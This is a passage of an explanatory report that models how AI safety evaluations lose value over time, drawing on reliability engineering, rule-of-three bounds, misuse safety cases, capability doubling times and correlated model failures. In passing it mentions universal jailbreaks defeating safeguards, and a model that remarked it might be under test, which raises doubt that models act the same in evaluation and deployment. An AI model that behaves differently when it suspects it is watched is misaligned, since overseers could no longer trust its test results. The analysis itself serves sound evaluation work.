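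The researchers then tried giving each approval its own lifetime, estimated by dividing the system's distance from the limit by its recent speed of change. In a made-up example, packet loss is four percentage points below its limit and has been changing by half a point per step, so the approval lasts eight steps. This method cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8 percent. In the sensor network, the system's average performance score stayed at −960, whereas a fixed deadline for all approvals lowered it to −1,200. The researchers tested this trade-off in only one simulator.

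These measurements all come from simulators. The length of time a step represents varies between them, and the main results come from a fixed rule, not an AI approver. A company therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how fast a chatbot's safety evaluation expires. But one idea does carry over, which is that an approval's lifetime depends on how close the system was to the limit as well as on how fast things are changing.

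### How fast capabilities are moving

AISI has measured how quickly AI models' cyberattack skills are improving. It uses time horizons like METR's, but here it reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

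These estimates are uncertain. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research ran its own study with ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. For software tasks in general, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024.

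Doubling times describe the best model available at each date. A frozen model doesn't follow this trend, so its own test result doesn't go out of date at the same rate. The rate matters when a company replaces the model, or when attackers use newer models against an unchanged system.

Dividing distance by speed works here too. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers find that a company's best model can handle one-hour hacking tasks, and the company considers eight-hour tasks dangerous. That is three doublings away, which would take 24 months at AISI's earlier rate and about 14 at its later one. If the model can already handle four-hour tasks, only one doubling is left, which would take 8 months at the earlier rate and less than 5 at the later one. If the test is saturated, nobody knows how many doublings are left, so the time can't be calculated.

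### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

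According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because people put little effort into their answers and individual speedups don't translate into company-wide ones.

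The index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could show others how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

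The magazine Mother Jones noted that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and that one co-author turned down a job offer from the company during the project. It also reported that OpenAI, using a similar measure, had found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. So the doubling is an estimate for one company, and outsiders can't reproduce it.

The pace of AI progress is also hard to see from outside the labs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in speed. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models. An evaluation schedule that relies on public releases may therefore be based on a pace that is already out of date.

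In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed the part about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the report's public version understated the acceleration under way. The review came out on November 5, 113 days after the date it covers. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, so the judgement of low risk applied to models that were no longer the company's newest.

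### Does evidence decay at a steady rate?

Srivastava and Sah propose that companies treat safety evidence as something that loses value over time. In their framework, a decision to keep a system in use needs a certain level of confidence, τ, which the company sets in advance according to how bad a mistake would be. Let C₀ be the confidence that the evidence supported on the day of the evaluation, and let k be a decay rate for that kind of evidence, which is a different quantity from the fault rate λ. After t months, confidence is roughly

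C(t) = C₀ × e^(−kt)

and the evidence expires when C(t) falls to τ, which happens after ln(C₀/τ)/k months. With a starting confidence of 0.95, a threshold of 0.80 and a decay rate of 0.05 per month, that is about three and a half months. At a rate of 0.01, it is about 17 months. These inputs are illustrative.

Srivastava and Sah want companies to estimate k from data and schedule evaluations by it rather than by the calendar. They don't give an estimate, saying only that a stable classifier in a steady environment might keep its approval for years, while an AI agent in a changing market might need a new one within weeks. To measure k, someone would have to repeat the same evaluation on many systems after different delays and record when each earlier result stopped holding. A capability doubling time can't replace k, because the same rate of growth uses up a narrow safety margin sooner than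 a wide one.

Another problem with the formula is that confidence falls to zero as evidence ages, although Srivastava and Sah say it should eventually return to what it would have been with no evidence. If a company's confidence would be 0.30 without any test, it should fall from 0.95 towards 0.30, and in the example above it would reach the threshold after a little over five months.

They call the exponential form illustrative and accept that real decay is often sudden. Measurements by Shraga and colleagues support this. In the self-repairing marketplace, 16.5 percent of verdicts had changed after one step. If agreement with the first verdict fell exponentially towards zero, about 76 percent would have changed after eight steps, but the measured share was 32.7 percent. A curve that levels off could fit these two points. The loss was more sudden in the sensor network and the cloud service,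 where nearly half the verdicts had changed after one step and the share then barely moved.

There is a case for modeling the chance that a passed evaluation still holds as exponential decay. Suppose that changes big enough to void a result arrive at random, on average k times a month, and nobody can see them. The chance that none has arrived after t months is then e^(−kt). If k is 0.05, a six-month-old result has about a 74 percent chance of still holding. This is how confident an observer with no other information should be in the result. For any single system, the evidence is good until such a change occurs and of little use afterwards, so it doesn't decay gradually.

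The curve therefore suits drift better than triggers. The imaginary chatbot's maker knows that it added email in June. Under a smooth curve, the maker's confidence that the chatbot doesn't send private files to strangers would have fallen slightly each month from January and would still be fairly high in July. But unless some unseen change had intervened, January's evidence was about as good in May as in January, and it stopped supporting the claim on the day the email tool went live.

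## How is the added risk of a postponed evaluation calculated?

If unseen changes arrive at random, the chance that at least one has created a dangerous fault grows with every month since the last test. Reliability engineers turned this idea into a formula for equipment such as emergency pumps and gas detectors, which stand idle until an accident. Zio (2024), in *Availability of Systems*, a lecture from the Politecnico di Milano, calls a breakage in such equipment an unrevealed failure. The plant runs as before, so nobody notices the failure until someone tests the part or an emergency requires it.

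Nuclear engineers were publishing this kind of calculation by 1980. *The Unavailability of Systems Under Periodic Test and Maintenance* (Apostolakis and Chu, 1980) gives simple formulas for reactor safety systems whose full analysis usually required a simulation. Other industries call the periodic check a proof test. The international standard for electronic safety equipment, IEC 61508, requires engineers to estimate the average probability that the equipment will fail when needed (Brissaud and Oliveira, *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, 2015).

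A chatbot's filter is similar to this equipment. It does nothing visible until someone makes a dangerous request, so a weakness in it can go unnoticed for months. The AI fault rates in the examples below are illustrative, not measured.

### The basic formula

Start with three assumptions. New hidden faults arrive at random at a constant rate λ, a test every T months finds all of them, and the developer repairs them immediately. The chance that no fault has arrived t months after a test is e^(−λt), so the chance that at least one is present is 1 − e^(−λt). This chance is zero just after a test, climbs until the next one, and then drops back to zero. To get the average, add up the chance over the whole interval and divide by its length:

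(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2. About λT faults arrive during an interval, and each stays for half the interval on average because it is as likely to arrive early as late.

Suppose λ is 0.05 a month, or one new fault every 20 months.

| Months between tests | Average chance that a hidden fault is present | Shortcut, λT/2 | Chance just before the next test |
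| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 13.6% | 15% | 25.9% |
| 12 | 24.8% | 30% | 45.1% |

The average is the expected share of time the equipment spends broken, so 13.6 percent means about 25 days in every six months. Zio warns that it is not strictly a probability. The risk on any given day depends on how long ago the last test was.

### What one skipped test adds

Suppose the chatbot's maker tests every three months and skips one test, leaving a six-month gap. The simplest way to compare the two schedules is to count fault-months, where one fault-month is one hidden fault in use for one month. This count measures exposure if all faults are equally harmful.

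With both tests, an average of 0.15 faults appear each quarter, and each lasts a month and a half on average. That is 0.225 fault-months per quarter, or 0.45 over the half-year. Without the first test, an average of 0.3 faults appear over the half-year and each lasts three months on average, for a total of 0.9 fault-months. If the three assumptions hold, skipping the first test doubles the exposure whatever the fault rate λ, because both totals are proportional to λ.

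A short delay adds much less exposure than a skipped test. If the test due in month three is run in month four and the next one stays in month six, exposure rises only from 0.45 to 0.5 fault-months. A two-month delay raises it to 0.65. In general, a delay of d months adds λd² fault-months, so halving the delay cuts the added exposure to a quarter. The late test offsets part of the added exposure because it also catches faults that arrived after the original date.

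This calculation assumes that the next test keeps its original date. If the maker counts three months from each late test and is a month late every time, it is in effect testing every four months, and the average chance of a hidden fault permanently rises from 7.1 percent to 9.4 percent. A backlog that never shrinks has the same effect, even if no single test is very late.

### Faults that the tests can't find

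No AI evaluation finds every fault. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, account for incomplete tests by splitting the fault rate into one part for faults that routine tests can detect and another for faults they can't. The elapsed time used for the detectable faults resets to zero at every test, while the time used for the others keeps increasing.

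If tests can detect 60 percent of faults and λ is 0.05 a month, detectable faults arrive at a rate of 0.03 a month and undetectable ones at 0.02. Quarterly testing keeps the average chance that a detectable fault is present at about 4 percent. The chance that an undetectable fault is present reaches 21 percent after a year and 38 percent after two, even if every test is on time. Testing monthly would reduce only the chance of a detectable fault.

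Brissaud and Oliveira's work on industrial equipment divides faults more finely, into those that automatic checks detect at once, those that only a proof test detects, and those that nobody detects until the equipment fails in a real emergency. In one of their example configurations, automatic checks find a quarter of dangerous faults and yearly proof tests find 70 percent of the rest, which leaves 22.5 percent undetected. The basic formula, applied to a single device over the eight years they consider, gives about 10 percent unavailability from the undetectable faults and only about 3 percent from those that proof tests find. Four modelling methods gave very similar results for their examples, so the choice of method matters little. However, all four rely on the same inputs, including the share of undetectable faults, which nobody can observe directly.

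Brissaud and colleagues show how to estimate coverage when a more thorough test is available. They consider 24 oxygen sensors in four installations over four years. Staff gave the sensors a partial check every three months and a full one each year. The partial checks found 16 failures and the full checks found 35. These 51 failures over 96 sensor-years give a fault rate of about one every two years per sensor. The partial checks found 31 percent of the failures, but they could not catch those that occurred in the last three months of each year. Correcting for that gives a coverage of 42 percent.

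AI developers can copy only part of this, because they have no full test to compare with. They could estimate the routine suite's coverage by checking how many of the faults found in a long red-teaming campaign it would also have caught. But the campaign will miss some faults too, and if the routine suite misses the same ones, the estimate will be too high.

The basic formula also assumes that the system starts without faults. Zio's fuller version adds a chance, Q₀, that a part will fail when called on regardless of its age, and a chance that maintenance staff leave it disabled by mistake. For an AI model, Q₀ can stand for faults present at release that the tests don't examine. If Q₀ is 10 percent, the average chance of a hidden fault with six-monthly tests is about 22 percent, not 14. Testing can also cause problems, including wear, new defects and equipment that staff put back incorrectly,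 according to nuclear-safety lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Evaluations don't wear out a model, but the repairs that follow may mean retraining it, which can introduce faults.

### When faults speed up or arrive together

The constant fault rate is another doubtful assumption. A developer that keeps adding tools, users and more capable models may create faults faster each month. If λ starts at 0.05 and doubles every six months, the chance that a new fault arrives within six months of a test is 35 percent, compared with 26 percent at a constant rate. The expected number of faults is 44 percent higher, but exposure is only 28 percent higher, at 1.15 fault-months instead of 0.9, because many of the extra faults arrive late and have less time to do harm.

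The chance of a new fault rises to 58 percent in the next six months, so a postponement that was tolerable in the first half of the year may be a poor choice in the second. The six-month doubling is illustrative. AISI's doubling times for hacking skills can't replace it, because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily develop faults twice as fast.

Faults may also come in groups. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that failures in field records often vary more than a constant random rate would predict and depend on one another. Adding one email tool, for example, could create several weaknesses on the same day. If faults always arrived in pairs, at the same overall average of 0.05 a month, the expected exposure between six-monthly tests would still be 0.9 fault-months. But the average chance of having any fault would fall from 13.6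 percent to 7.1 percent, because faults would arrive on fewer occasions, two at a time. Looking only at that chance would make the system seem safer. Failures shared by several systems are a further complication, covered in the next section.

### From hidden faults to expected harm

A hidden fault does no damage until someone runs into it or exploits it. Expected harm is therefore the number of fault-months multiplied by the number of attempts per month that could exploit the fault, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose the chatbot's email fault would attract ten attempts a month, one in five would succeed, and each success would cause $50,000 in damage. One fault-month would then cost $100,000 on average, and skipping a quarterly test, which adds 0.45 fault-months, would cost $45,000.

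*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler version for faults that are already present. It multiplies the number of requests by the measured chance of failure to get the expected number of failures. It reports 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts. The result depends heavily on the definition of failure. Gemma, a Google model, failed to refuse 14.14 percent of the time, which would mean about 141,000 failures in a million requests like those in the test. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.10 percent of the time, which may annoy users but rarely endangers anyone. A developer that counts both as failures will get a total that is a poor measure of harm.

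These products assume that the number of attempts doesn't depend on the fault. That is reasonable for a gas detector, because a broken detector doesn't make a leak more likely. In Brissaud and Oliveira's setting, real emergencies occur at most once a year. A popular chatbot gets dangerous requests all the time, and attackers look for weak spots and tell others about them. The number of attempts can therefore jump as soon as a fault becomes known, which makes a simple product too low. Heavy use also exposes some faults sooner, because victims complain, but only after the harm has started.

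Tests also differ from real use in scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a model often handles orders of magnitude more requests after release than during testing, so failures that never appeared in the tests can happen many times overall. The paper proposes a method that forecasts risk at up to a thousand times as many requests as the developer tested. This accounts for scale, but the forecast still depends on test requests that resemble the ones users will send.

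### Where the fault rate could come from

It is hard to estimate λ from incident counts because a count isn't a rate. Two incidents in a thousand tasks call for a very different response from two in a billion. Pan and colleagues observe that AI incident records rarely include how much the systems were used, and they want registries to publish the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls alongside each report. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, add that developers may publicise successes but not failures, and that it is hard to tell how much of an incident is due to the AI rather than its user. Incident counts also leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

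Developers can run repeated tests themselves, but running the same prompt many times on one version of a model mostly measures how often an existing fault shows itself, not how often new ones arise. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports 100 runs per configuration on a small Gemma model, which still failed about 5.5 percent of the time at temperature zero, the setting that makes outputs most predictable. The estimated failure rate was near zero with only a few repeats and settled only after a moderate number. To estimate λ, a developer would need to repeat a fixed test suite over many months and versions and count the new faults each time, as in the oxygen-sensor data.

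The tests should also resemble real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the chance that an image classifier or similar component gets a random input wrong. It weights each region of possible inputs by how often the component will meet it in operation, and combines this with how well the component resists small changes to inputs in that region. The paper tests the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. An underwater vehicle's range of inputs is fairly stable, but a chatbot's users can start asking for different things within a week, so the weights given to its inputs go out of date along with its test results.

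Expert judgement can fill gaps, and regulators have long used it in nuclear safety. Jackson and colleagues found it slow and expensive because it needs a trained facilitator to limit bias. Experts also struggle to make informed estimates without incidents or evaluation results to calibrate against, so an expert estimate of λ can't be much better than the data behind it.

### What a clean test result rules out

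A system that shows no failures in a test may still fail sometimes. If the true chance of failure is p per attempt, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n. The failure rate is therefore below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. A perfect score on AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts, is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.57 percent, or 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar requests. A clean run on 2,100 prompts lowers the limit to 0.14 percent. Kaur still sees some value in benchmarks, since 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and many existing suites are larger than that.

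A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares two imaginary models, one that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and a safer one that does so once in 2,000. The riskier model is 77 percent as likely as the safer one to pass all 520 prompts, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. If the riskier model's harm rate were below about 1 in 70,000, and the safer one's were half that, even 100,000 clean attempts couldn't halve the odds of having the riskier model.

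Better attacks can provide stronger evidence of safety than additional passive prompts. Suppose a skilled red team would break a dangerous system 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 passive prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams. A method that breaks 90 percent of safe and unsafe systems alike provides no evidence when it fails, however impressive it looks.

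The rule of three needs the number of attempts, which developers don't always give. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits selected results from several developers and points out that "0%" without a denominator doesn't even establish that there were no failures, because the number may have been rounded. With no failures in 20 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, compared with 0.015 percent for none in 20,000. Even when developers give a count, it may not be the number of independent attempts. In the audit, OpenAI's count came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's was a number of tasks, with 30 tries at each. The audit chose one early result for each developer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

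A low failure rate for one version doesn't establish a low rate of new faults, λ, either. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on λ is three divided by the number of fault-free months, so a year of clean evaluations shows only that λ is below about 0.25 a month, or three new faults a year. Showing that λ is below 0.05 a month would take 60 clean months with perfect tests and 100 with 60 percent coverage. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and at that pace a company would go through about 24 models in 60 months. It could collect the same evidence faster by following 20 systems for three months each, but only if their faults were independent.

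### A safety case with a deadline

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a developer could link repeated testing to a limit on expected harm. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the claim is that the assistant adds less than a threshold amount of expected harm per year.

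The developer hires a red team and records how much time its members need to get past the safeguards for each harmful request. It then estimates how many people a year will attempt the harm, how much time they are willing to spend, their chance of success after a given time, and the damage from a success. It multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage to get the annual risk, then subtracts the risk without the assistant to get the risk that the assistant adds. Suppose that ten people a year try, that each success costs $1 billion, and that the average chance of success is 1 percent without the assistant, 3 percent with an unprotected assistant and 1.2 percent with a protected one. The unprotected assistant then adds $200 million a year in expected damage, and the protected one adds $20 million.

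In this model, the safeguards work by delaying the novice. If a novice needs 10 days of questions to reach a given chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches that chance only on day 50, and many will have given up by then.

The calculation can go out of date the day someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the assistant to answer any request. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by starting attempts at random times and then having every safeguard fail at once. With their example settings, annual risk crossed the threshold after three months, because people partway through an attempt still needed time to finish. The argument holds because the hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of finding the problem, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month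 grace period an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

The grace period begins when the developer finds out about a jailbreak, so the argument depends on continuous testing. In the example, the red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets. If the developer instead tested every three months, a jailbreak that appeared just after one test could go unnoticed for three months and stay open for a fourth, by which time the risk would have crossed the threshold. With these settings, tests can be at most two months apart if the risk is to stay below the threshold. Postponing an evaluation by a few weeks can therefore invalidate this kind of safety case even if the evaluation later finds nothing wrong.

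Clymer and colleagues call the risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more people to try, which seems optimistic. The simulation covers only harms that take a novice at least two weeks, and they leave faster ones, such as the chatbot's one-minute email leak, as an open problem. They also assume that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in real use. In 2025 they supported this partly by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. This is harder to assume after Apollo's later trouble with Claude Opus 4.6, which often remarked that it might be in a test, though a model can notice a test without cheating on it.

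### Can anyone put a number on a rare catastrophe?

All of these calculations need a value for λ or something like it, and for the worst outcomes nobody has one. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, clean benchmark results can't establish rates that low, and experts have little to calibrate their estimates against. Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Classical risk assessment, which began with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail before they assign probabilities. A language model that works on open-ended tasks can fail in ways nobody listed. Risk models also tend to treat their inputs as independent, even though a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

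Some researchers are trying to measure rarer behaviours. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method steers the model towards harmful outputs and uses rare-event statistics to estimate how often they would appear without steering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a method that provoked extreme consumption of computing resources in 12 models and estimated how likely it was in ordinary use. These methods can reduce uncertainty about λ for behaviours that testers already know to look for, but they don't help with failures that testers haven't anticipated.

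Jackson and colleagues still favour quantifying, because numbers let people compare risks, set thresholds and decide which tests to fund, and because building a model requires people to state their assumptions. They describe one approach that reports risk in broad bands instead of single probabilities. Clymer and colleagues also think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warn that too many cautious assumptions can raise false alarms.

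Skipping a test doubles exposure whatever the value of λ, the rate of new faults, so a developer can compare two schedules for the same system without knowing λ. Whether the test is worth its price does depend on λ, but a developer can calculate how high λ would have to be for the test to pay for itself. In the email example, a fault-month cost $100,000, and skipping a quarterly test adds 9λ fault-months. If the test costs $18,000, it pays for itself when λ is above 0.02 a month, or one new fault every 50 months. The maker added two faults in six months, so it doesn't need a precise estimate to know that it should run the test.

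For a rare catastrophe, the same method may not settle whether to test. Suppose a hidden fault would cause $50 million of expected harm for each month in use, and the quarterly test costs $450,000. The test is worth running if λ is above 0.001 a month. Five experts estimate λ at one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. Three of the five estimates are below 0.001, so a majority vote would favor skipping the test. But the average is 0.0022, more than twice the break-even rate, and 90 percent of it comes from the highest estimate. The decision then depends on whether the expert who gave that estimate has good reasons for it, which the others can ask about.

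## Do failures in AI systems happen independently of one another?

The calculations so far cover one system at a time. A backlog usually contains several, and the chance that they fail together depends on what they have in common. If two companies run their customer-service chatbots on the same model, any weakness in the model's weights is present in both chatbots. Different models may still share training data, training methods or the model that graded their safety tests. Two models with different names are sometimes adaptations of the same base model.

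### Ten overdue systems

As an illustration, suppose a company has ten deployed systems with overdue evaluations, and each has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden fault. The single-system formula gives about that chance one month after a perfect test if λ is 0.05 a month.

Suppose each of ten systems has a 0.05 chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one system is faulty is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, and the chance that all ten are faulty is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the systems are instead copies of one model and every fault comes from the model, either all ten are faulty or none is, so both chances are 0.05.

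Reliability engineers often describe the cases in between with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. If p is each system's chance of a fault, the common cause occurs with probability βp, and each system also has a chance of about (1 − β)p of developing a fault of its own. The chance that all ten are faulty is then

βp + (1 − βp) × ((1 − β)p)¹⁰

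With p at 0.05 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.005 and the second is negligible.

| | Independent faults | β = 0.1 | One shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of faulty systems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Chance that five or more are faulty | 0.00006 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | 0.0000000000001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

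If a tenth of the faults in ten AI systems have a common cause, the chance that at least one system is faulty barely changes, but the chance that all ten are faulty is about 50 billion times higher than if the faults were independent. A company that only adds up the ten risks gets an expected 0.5 faulty systems in every column, so its total doesn't show whether the faults share a cause.

The difference matters because repair staff are limited. Suppose all the faults are found on the same day and the company can repair one system a day. One faulty system then stays in use for one more day, but ten faulty systems stay in use for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 system-days. The expected total is 2.75 system-days if the ten share every fault and about 0.6 if the faults are independent.

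The beta-factor model is crude, since its common cause affects every system or none, whereas a flaw in one vendor's email tool would affect only the systems that use it. But the model needs just one extra number, which a company could start to estimate by checking whether each fault it finds in one system is also present in the others.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers have long tried to make failures independent. In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same task, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models have made code cheap to produce. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they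 will fail together only once in a million runs.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

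Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, that would have happened on about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

According to calculations from the published tables, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, the pair would have failed together on 0.4. A second program would therefore have cut failures more than fifty-fold, but joint failures were still about 36 times as common as independence would imply. Treated as a beta factor, the share of failures common to both programs is roughly 0.02. This is the only measured value here, and it comes from student programs of the 1980s.

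Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. These mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics, not from the specification.

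Knight and Leveson suggested, among other explanations, that compilers and ordinary tests may catch one-off slips but miss the misconceptions that programmers share. If AI development works the same way, the faults that a developer's routine tests leave for a deferred evaluation to find will be more dependent than the faults already fixed, and a β estimated from the fixed faults will be too low.

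The experiment covered one small task, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that it may still work. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, confirming that they fail together only once in a trillion would take trillions of runs.

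### Systems that share data or a base model

Machine-learning systems have more ways to share a fault than separately written programs, because their developers reuse each other's data and models. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether this leads several systems to fail the same people. Their score is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders' systems each misjudge 10 percent of applicants, independent failures would lead both to misjudge the same 1 percent. If they both misjudge the same 3 percent, the score is 3.

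In one set of experiments, small groups of simple models were trained to make related predictions, such as whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance. Sometimes all the models in a group learned from the same records, and sometimes each learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Across three datasets and four types of model, groups that shared records generally made errors on more of the same people, although there were exceptions. Error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, so a developer who looked only at each system's error rate would have missed the difference.

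Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues expected models adapted from CLIP, a large image model, to share more failures than models they trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities, but the adapted models shared fewer. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the small celebrity dataset. When the base was a language model, shared failures depended on the method of adaptation and were most common when the researchers left the base unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it. A shared base is a reason to check for shared faults, but a developer can't infer the size of β from it.

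### Mistakes that language models share

There is much more data for language models, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two multiple-choice leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, 12,032 questions and more options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for guessing.

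Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A company that buys from two suppliers to spread its risk might have no way to learn that their models are nearly the same.

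Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each of up to 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every job, so these rejections may not all be errors.

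Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same connection with accuracy using a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and includes the probability each model gave to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, but the study could not establish the cause.

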